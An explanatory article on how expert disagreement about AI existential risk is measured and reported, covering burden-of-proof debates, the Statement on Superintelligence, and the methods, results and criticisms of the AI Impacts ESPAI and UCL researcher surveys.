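# Doubts about AI safety claims among the public and technical communities, and how expert disagreement on AI risk is measured and reported

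## What "no consensus that AI is safe" means

Some people who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) say that it is safe, or that its makers have it under control. Others say that it could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. Nobody can check either claim against events that have not happened, so both camps appeal to expert opinion, drawn from surveys, forecasting tournaments and open letters. People summarize much of this evidence by saying that there is no consensus that AI is safe. That is probably true, but it means less than many listeners suppose.

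"Experts" here can mean several groups. AI researchers publish on machine learning, many of them at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference. Safety researchers are a small part of that field and work on keeping advanced systems under human control. Forecasters have a record of predicting events in general and may know little about AI. Practitioners, such as programmers, open-source developers and security researchers, build software with AI or defend software against it. The evidence also includes opinion polls of the public, who are not considered experts.

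Expert groups overlap, but their views on AI risk differ. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap is wide, though the safety researchers' average is rough because they made up only 9% of the sample, about ten people at most.

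An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. "Doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something wider, so two people who give the same number may have different events in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. Field's threshold was the ability to do scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

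### Four statements about agreement

People often run together four statements about what experts think:

- Experts agree that AI is safe.
- Experts agree that AI is dangerous.
- Experts do not agree that AI is safe.
- Experts do not agree either way.

"Experts do not agree that AI is safe" means only that the claim "experts agree that AI is safe" is false. It is true if nearly every expert thinks AI is dangerous, and also if expert opinion is widely divided. Suppose, for example, that a hundred experts give the following probabilities that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

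| Number of experts | Probability each gives |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 5% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 10 | 60% |

Suppose also that an answer below 1% counts as calling AI safe, an answer of 10% or more counts as calling it dangerous, and agreement requires at least 90 of the hundred experts. Then 40 experts call AI safe, 35 call it dangerous and 25 do neither, so they do not agree that AI is safe or that it is dangerous. If 95 of them had answered 60%, they would still not agree that AI is safe, but they would agree that it is dangerous. Someone who hears only that there is no consensus that AI is safe cannot tell which of these two situations is the case.

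It matters which average a report gives. In the same invented example, the median (the middle answer when all the answers are put in order) is 5%. The mean (the sum of the answers divided by the number of people) is about 9.8%, and more than half of it comes from the ten people who said 60%. Real surveys show a similar gap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4% for a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median was 5%. Neither average is a figure the respondents agree on, and in the invented example only a quarter of the experts said 5%.

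Whether experts agree that AI is safe also depends on the cut-off for "safe". *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests, purely as an illustration, that a regulator might tolerate a 1 in 100,000 risk that AI systems escape human control with catastrophic results. The most optimistic experts in the table put the risk at 0.1%, a hundred times that threshold. By this standard, none of the hundred experts calls AI safe, and if "dangerous" means anything above the threshold, all hundred agree that AI is dangerous. Because the same answers can produce a different consensus under a different threshold, a claim about consensus means very little unless it states the threshold.

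Even careful writers slip between these statements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that experts differ in their assessment. Two pages later, they write that the field has a broad consensus that catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems whose goals depart from what their makers intended) is a significant threat that needs addressing. Both can be true, since people who disagree about a probability may still agree that the problem deserves work. But one of the figures they cite for this consensus describes a minority, the 38% of surveyed researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

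### The burden of proof

A lack of consensus on safety has practical consequences only when combined with a rule about who must prove what. A permissive rule lets a developer build a system unless someone shows it is dangerous, while a precautionary rule forbids building it until someone shows it is safe. When experts agree, the two rules usually lead to the same decision. When experts are divided, as in the table, the permissive rule lets the developer go ahead and the precautionary rule does not. People who stress that there is no consensus on safety are usually arguing for the precautionary rule, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

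The best-known example is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. By June 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures.

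The wording is narrower than much of the commentary on it. The signatories ask that experts agree superintelligence is safe before it is developed. They do not assert that experts agree on the danger, and a person could sign while thinking today's chatbots harmless. In the organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and as a demand for adequate safety measures. In the same release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "experts want to ban it". A list of signatures cannot support that claim about experts as a body, because nobody knows how many experts saw the text and declined to sign.

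Senator Bernie Sanders brought the idea to the U.S. Senate in March 2026, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which quotes the consensus condition among its findings. The bill would halt construction of large AI data centres until new laws require, among other things, federal approval of AI products before release. By September the AI researcher Jacob Coxon and other industry insiders were warning that AI could wipe out humanity if left unchecked, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). No degree of expert agreement would lift a permanent ban, so the question of who bears the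 burden of proof would no longer arise.

Supporters of the precautionary rule point out that other industries already follow it. Wasil and colleagues cite American nuclear regulation, which requires reactor designers to show that core damage will occur less than once in 10,000 years. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the party creating a possible irreversible harm should carry the burden of proof because it often holds most of the information about that harm. This legal argument comes from Judge Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand returned to the International Court of Justice over French nuclear tests. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a milder reading of the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty allows but does not require governments to restrict a technology.

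Katja Grace leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which the median researcher has put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or 10%. In the AI Impacts *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace responds to the objection that researchers have no sound basis for such numbers. Grace treats the numbers as rough estimates but argues that even uncertain guesses are informative, because they show that "the default assumption in confident safety was mistaken". The answers contradict the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which Grace says would give the public good reason to relax if it were true.

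This use of a survey is fairly robust because it supports only a modest claim. Refuting "experts agree that AI is safe" only requires finding that a good share of experts are not confident that it is. The refutation would stand whether the true median risk estimate were 2% or 15%. However, Grace's argument does not show that experts agree AI is dangerous.

### Is disagreement just normal?

One reply is that every young technology divides opinion. A reader commenting on *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, asked whether any technology had ever met the Statement's two conditions, and went through the examples of fire, the printing press, cars and mobile phones. Climate science is a closer parallel. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) acknowledges that AI researchers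 disagree widely now, and notes that climate scientists also disagreed before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began its work in 1988.

Bommasani's paper also exposes a practical gap in the Statement, which does not specify who would certify that experts had reached a consensus. By scientific consensus, Bommasani means general agreement among experts that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time, which a vote does not produce. A survey can reveal that this agreement is missing, but it is much less clear who could confirm that it exists. Instead of voting, IPCC authors meet repeatedly, argue, and record dissent where they cannot agree. Bommasani found no established process of this kind for AI policy, though the paper predates the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, whose function was still unclear to him.

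Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated Tegmark in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, published by Shapira. Ball argues that regulators rarely ask a company to prove a negative. Aviation regulators check whether turbine blades and other parts meet set standards, rather than demanding proof that an aeroplane will never crash. He says nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also argues that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, which a ban would allow only a few licensed researchers to do. Finally, he expects industries that fear competition from AI to use any licensing body against useful products.

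Tegmark answers that the company need only estimate the risk numerically and persuade independent experts that it is low enough, as reactor designers do. Mowshowitz, though he agrees with Tegmark about the ban, also doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for an acceptably low risk. Requiring low risk instead of proof answers the complaint about proving a negative. It leaves Ball's difficulty about research largely unresolved, since an estimate for a reactor draws on physics and operating records, and no comparable record exists for superintelligence.

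The "young technology" reply is right that expert disagreement does not show that AI is dangerous, but it largely misses the burden-of-proof argument, which concerns who should bear the risk while the disagreement lasts. The comparison with cars is weak there, because people learned to make cars safer from crashes that did not threaten humanity as a whole. Ball accepts that courts cannot compensate anyone after an extinction and that extreme risks are a classic case for rules made in advance. His main disagreement with the argument is over whether anyone has given persuasive evidence of how an extinction would happen, which cannot be settled by counting the experts on each side.

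A wide spread of estimates does not always matter for policy. The essayist Hanania looked at researchers' answers and concluded that "the field can't agree on anything". A reader replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Another noted that some optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to intervene, in which case their optimism is not an argument against intervention. Both points seem right, though the first does not apply to anyone whose own estimate is close to zero.

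### Doubt of assurances and doubt of warnings

In public argument about AI, "scepticism about AI safety" can mean either doubt of assurances that AI is safe or under control, which come from companies or officials, or doubt of warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its press release (2023) listed the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. The same day the Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

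Tegmark doubts the assurances and believes the warnings, while Ball thinks the warnings are exaggerated and suspects that no leading company would release a model that looked able to overthrow a government. Many people fit neither pattern. For example, a programmer who thinks AI companies exaggerate the power of their products may dismiss talk of extinction as part of the exaggeration, and for the same reason disbelieve a company's promise that its model will not leak customers' data. These two doubts are consistent because they concern different claims, and in this case both come from distrust of the speaker.

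Field's survey offers some evidence that such mixtures are common among experts. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements and would belong in both groups if sorted into believers and sceptics. The exact share means little because the survey received only 111 answers from 1,090 invitations, and wanting researchers to be concerned is not quite the same as disbelieving a company's assurances.

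## Asking thousands of researchers for the probability of extinction

The best-known estimate of the danger that AI researchers see in their own field is 5%, the median answer in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Results have been published for the first three rounds, of which the 2023 round is by far the largest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 results, first as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and then in a peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025).

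### How AI Impacts collected the answers

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts chose whom to invite from a list, called a sampling frame, of everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed, which left 18,459 people who could have received an invitation.

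Publication record is a transparent test of expertise, since anyone can look up who published where, but it captures only one kind. It includes a student with a single paper on image recognition but excludes an engineer who builds the largest models and never publishes. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the team still left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI. The complaint is fair, and the results are best read as the views of people who publish in mainstream machine learning.

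Before the main mailing, the team tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to one random group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity for completing the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. Researchers also received an advance notice and at least four reminders. When the survey closed on 24 October 2023, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

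That rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%. A later University College London survey of AI researchers, similar in size, had a response rate of 4%.

The invitations gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. If they had, people who worry about AI might have been more likely than others to reply. The emails did name the organisers and their institutions and link to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, tried different logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

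To keep the questionnaire short, the team put most questions to a random subset of respondents. Half of the respondents received one wording of the question about extinction, and a quarter received each of two others. About 95% of all respondents answered one of the three wordings, and 97% answered a further question about the long-run effects of AI. Some readers have mistaken the smaller number of answers to each wording for a sign that people skipped the question.

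### Four questions about catastrophe

All three extinction questions are about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first, the cause is "future AI advances" of any kind, with no deadline. The second narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third is the same as the first but adds the deadline "within the next 100 years".

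All respondents received the question about long-run effects. They had to assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
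|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, supposing high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. The 37.8% figure comes from the question with five outcomes, and the lowest share on the three direct questions was 41.2%.

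A minority of very high answers again pulls the means well above the medians. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. No answer can be below zero, so a report that "researchers put the risk at 5%" leaves out that about a quarter of them must have put it at 19% or higher.

People asked the second question, about losing control of AI, gave higher probabilities on average than people asked the first, about AI advances in general. The second probability should not exceed the first, because losing control is only one way AI advances could end or disempower humanity, and deliberate misuse is another. The survey assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and the 3.2-point gap between their means is about 2.7 times its standard error, more than chance would usually produce. Perhaps a named cause makes a disaster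 easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read the second question as asking how likely a catastrophe would be if people had already lost control. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the two questions as mostly consistent, which is true of their approximate size.

The low mean on the fourth question is also a little surprising, because "extremely bad" is if anything a wider category than extinction or disempowerment, and respondents had to assume very powerful AI. They probably gave each outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

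Many respondents saw some chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these net optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. The team also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, some researchers must think both that people's concerns come largely from misunderstandings and that the risk is significant.

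### What has changed since 2016

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first two extinction questions date from 2022, and their medians were 5% and 10% in both 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts added the version with a deadline in 2023.

Opinion changed more than these medians show. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% even when many answers above and below it change. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there. The share of respondents who supported giving AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

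Some of the change might come from inviting a wider group of researchers in 2023, but this effect is probably small. In 2022 the team invited only a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, of whom 738 replied. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from those two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest.

In a 2019 survey outside the ESPAI series, Zhang and colleagues asked about the same five outcomes. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 replied. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%. The difference between 2% and 5% is not large when individual answers range from zero to above 50%, but the 5% figure is less stable than it appears from the ESPAI rounds alone.

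The results of the 2024 round do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Grace described them as "coming soon" in a post on the AI Impacts blog on 31 October 2025. The creator of a question on the prediction market Manifold, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), was still waiting for them in March 2026. The newest published answers therefore date from October 2023 and cannot show how researchers have reacted to the events of 2026.

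### How far the wording moves the answers

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question rather than its substance. The ESPAI team expects such effects and looks for them by giving random groups different versions of the same question. The largest in the published rounds concern timing. The team asked half the respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and the other half for its probability by set dates. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

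Changing the definition made an even bigger difference. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. The two events sound nearly identical, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

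In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to measure how much the results depend on the analyst's choices. The reanalysis, which AI Impacts announced in December 2024, covers the timing questions but not the extinction questions. Adamczewski pooled tasks and occupations, used the median forecast instead of the mean, and estimated a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60%. Using the median changes the result considerably, but Adamczewski has little confidence that it is the better way to combine the forecasts.

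One of his examples also applies to the extinction figures. Suppose that two forecasters say 1% and 10%, which gives a mean of 5.5%. If the first forecaster lowers their estimate tenfold to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds falls much further, from 3.2% to 1.0%. To calculate it, turn each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the two odds together, take the square root and turn the result back into a probability. Whether a sceptic answers one in a hundred or one in a million therefore makes little difference to an ordinary mean, and none to a median of 5%, because both answers are below it.

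Some evidence suggests that people are not good at putting small probabilities into numbers. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the risk of extinction from AI in more than one format. In one format, participants first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Estimates in this format were lower by a factor of almost a million. For scale, 5% divided by a million is 1 in 20 million.

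If the same thing happened to AI researchers, the 5% median would be mostly a product of the answer box. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace takes this possibility seriously but thinks it unlikely, for several reasons. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange for those answers to be sincere while the 5s stood for tiny probabilities. Grace also knows of only one observation of the effect, and it is unclear whether a reminder about lightning makes answers more accurate. Finally, people who have thought a lot about advanced AI have presumably come across other small risks, yet their median on the extinction questions was 9%, against 5% for people who had thought about it little.

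The first two points are good answers to the idea that respondents rounded up. They are weaker against the worry that many people have no number in mind and write 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth mentioning". Such a person might just as sincerely write "1 in 100,000" in another format. The comparison with people who have thought more about the subject is hard to interpret because, as Grace and colleagues point out, worry may be what led those people to think about it. AI Impacts could easily test the effect of the format directly, since it already assigns wordings at random and could give the "1 in X" version to a few hundred of the researchers, but none of the published rounds included that version.

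### Objections to the questions and to the people asking them

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He said the questions invite "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism, and so draw attention away from more urgent problems.

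In the same article, Grace replies that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. The questionnaire's design also partly addresses Dietterich's objection. Only one of the four questions about catastrophe, the one with five outcomes, requires the assumption he rejects, though some questions on other topics do too. The three extinction questions do not mention high-level machine intelligence, so respondents who think nobody will ever build it could answer 0%. The medians were still 5% or 10%. Half of the respondents also saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

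Van Erven's point is harder to dismiss. The second extinction question at least names a cause, and the answers to it were higher, which suggests that what people picture has some influence on the number they give. Respondents also didn't have to explain their answers. Dietterich doubts that most of them do anything like a careful risk analysis in the time they have, and he must be right, given 16 minutes for the whole questionnaire. He would rather the money went to research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail. That is a good argument for doing more than surveys, but it does not show that the surveys misreport what researchers believe.

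Grace concedes most of the objection about disempowerment. The team added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens. As a result, it is impossible to tell from the answers how much of the 5% is literal extinction. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace writes that the share may be low, since some respondents named other disasters in their comments and AI researchers often seem to worry more about things other than extinction. She accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, especially since the two phrases may bring different causes to mind. Reporting the result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore goes beyond what the respondents said.

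Critics are also suspicious of the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 round. Open Philanthropy has promoted effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. According to Scientific American, some researchers suspect that the movement has influenced how the survey frames extinction. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money went to the respondents, and that it would be odd to spend roughly $100,000 on reducing bias if the team meant to introduce it elsewhere.

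This seems convincing as a defence against the charge of tampering with the answers. The team registered its analysis in advance and released the questions and the anonymised data, which let Adamczewski redo part of the work. However, funders can have an influence without tampering, because they help to decide which subjects get a large survey. A funder concerned mainly with discrimination or labour rights would probably have paid for a different questionnaire.

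A more basic objection is that AI researchers have no training in forecasting. Grace and colleagues agree, and cite earlier findings that subject experts often forecast poorly. They add that when answers vary this much, most of them cannot be close to the truth, but they argue that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. That holds when people err in different directions. If most researchers make the same mistake, such as writing 5% for anything unlikely, surveying more of them does not remove it. Grace also argues that governments have to act on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of well-informed people are better than unstated ones. She would rather the numbers prompt more careful study than have anyone act on the exact figures.

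### The 85% who did not answer

Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. The simple calculation below illustrates how robust the 5% figure is to this bias. It does not estimate what the missing researchers think.

Of those who answered the question with five outcomes, 57.8% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one. If respondents are 15% of the people invited and *x* is the share of non-respondents who would also have said 5% or more, then the share among everyone invited is

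0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × *x*.

The median stays at 5% or above as long as this sum is at least 50%. The first term is about 8.7%, so the second must be at least 41.3%, which means *x* must be at least 41.3 ÷ 0.85, or about 48.6%. The true median would be below 5% if the share of non-respondents who would say 5% or more were only about nine percentage points lower than the share of respondents who did.

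That margin is thin for such a widely quoted number. The more modest claim, that a substantial part of the field sees a real risk, has a much wider margin. If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give a probability of 5% or more, the share of all invited researchers giving that answer would still be about a third.

To see how respondents differed from non-respondents, the team looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and researchers in Asia were 84% as likely. The lower reply rate among highly cited researchers fits Mitchell's guess that busy senior people ignore such emails, as she did.

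Most of these imbalances would change the result little. The median probability of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the researchers. The median was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% for Europe and North America, so a better balance of regions would, if anything, raise the overall figure. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, slightly above the share among all respondents.

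Length of experience is a possible exception. The same share was 54.4% among people with at least five years in their field, 51.4% among those with ten and 48.0% among those with twenty. AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect, and the differences are small, but 48.0% is just below the 48.6% in the illustration. If non-respondents as a group thought like the most experienced respondents, the median would fall below 5%, though probably not by much.

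Comparing backgrounds cannot rule out response bias, because two professors of the same age, sex and country can hold opposite views about AI, and those views may be why one of them replied. The best evidence on this comes from respondents who had taken little interest in the subject, as they are unlikely to have taken part out of worry about AI. The team asked everyone how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", which meant at most that it had come up in conversation a few times, the median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

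In the survey, 10.3% of respondents said they had given the matter "a great deal" of thought, and Grace uses this figure as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Even if all of them had given an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, about 53% of the other respondents would have done so too. The participation of AI safety researchers therefore does not explain why the median is at least 5%.

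These checks do less to rule out the opposite problem, that people who find the subject silly stay away. About 95% of respondents who started the survey reached the end, and Grace calculates that the extinction medians would still be 5% if those who dropped out or skipped the question had been the least concerned. But another 492 people opened the questionnaire and left without answering anything. They could see three pages at most, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many of them probably left for other reasons. If all 492 had objected as Dietterich did and would have answered below 5%, the share at 5% or more would drop from 57.8% to about 49%, which would put the median below 5%. A surprisingly small group could therefore move the median, although it is very unlikely that all 492 felt that way.

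Nobody knows much about the far larger number who never opened the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could say why. Only twelve out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research. Grace infers that opinion might account for roughly a tenth of refusals, and doubts that it is even that many. Twelve volunteers are too few to settle the question. A better test, which Grace suggests among possible improvements, would be to pay some researchers much more than $50, so that more of the reluctant ones take part, and see how much the answers change.

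## Asking researchers what worries them most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The team published its first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues presented the figure as a corrective to what they see as the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

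The 2024 round of ESPAI, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, seems to point in the opposite direction from the UCL survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. When the three versions of the question are combined, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers answered in December 2024, five months after the UCL survey closed, so a change of mood is unlikely to explain the contrast.

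### Whom UCL asked and how many replied

The UCL team found its researchers through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. It collected 43,325 papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted between January 2020 and February 2024. These had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random 99,516 of them. This pool is much broader than the one ESPAI drew from six venues, since it includes social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who only apply it. Still, 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the most common countries were the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only. The team sent two reminders and did not pay respondents.

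Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the questionnaire, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, based on the number who started. Katja Grace, in the AI Impacts FAQ, puts the rate at 4%, which matches the number analysed (4,260 ÷ 99,516 is 4.3%). Both figures are valid, but 7.6% is the fairer comparison with ESPAI's 15% for 2023, which counts everyone who answered at least one question. Counting only people who finished gives 14% for ESPAI and 5.3% for the UCL survey. On either measure, ESPAI's 2023 response rate was about two to three times as high, though it fell to 10% in 2024. Dead addresses may account for part of the gap. AI Impacts subtracted them in 2023, while O'Donovan and colleagues do not mention doing so, and some of their invitees' papers were four years old.

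Grace also complains that the UCL team apparently threw out a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which presumably explains most of the 1,058 missing ones. Her criticism that they report no attempt to measure non-response bias is more serious. They accept that there is probably some self-selection. An unpaid survey from a department of science and technology studies might well attract people interested in the social effects of AI, but nobody has checked.

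### What the researchers wrote

The open question received 3,718 answers. The team tried topic-modelling software, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand instead. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, or codes. The team discussed these, refined them to 51, and assigned up to three to each answer.

| Code | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
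| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Replacement of human labour |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
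| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Nothing | 1.4% | No worry at all |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

No single worry dominated the researchers' answers. More of them named hype than existential risk, and some of those who named hype meant warnings about AI as well as sales talk. One complained that people overhype AI "or else see it as an evil in and of itself".

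Most researchers (87%) said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% said the risks are greater. Tech Brew (2025) splits the 87% into 54% who saw more benefits and 33% who saw an even balance. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 57% of the UK public thought the benefits at least matched the risks, and 28% thought the risks were greater. The gap was wider on whether AI can improve people's lives, with 36% of the public and fewer than 1% of researchers thinking it could not.

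The two groups agreed much more about harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. The comparison is rough because the researchers were surveyed worldwide in 2024 and the public in one country a year earlier, although UK-based researchers did not differ much from the rest.

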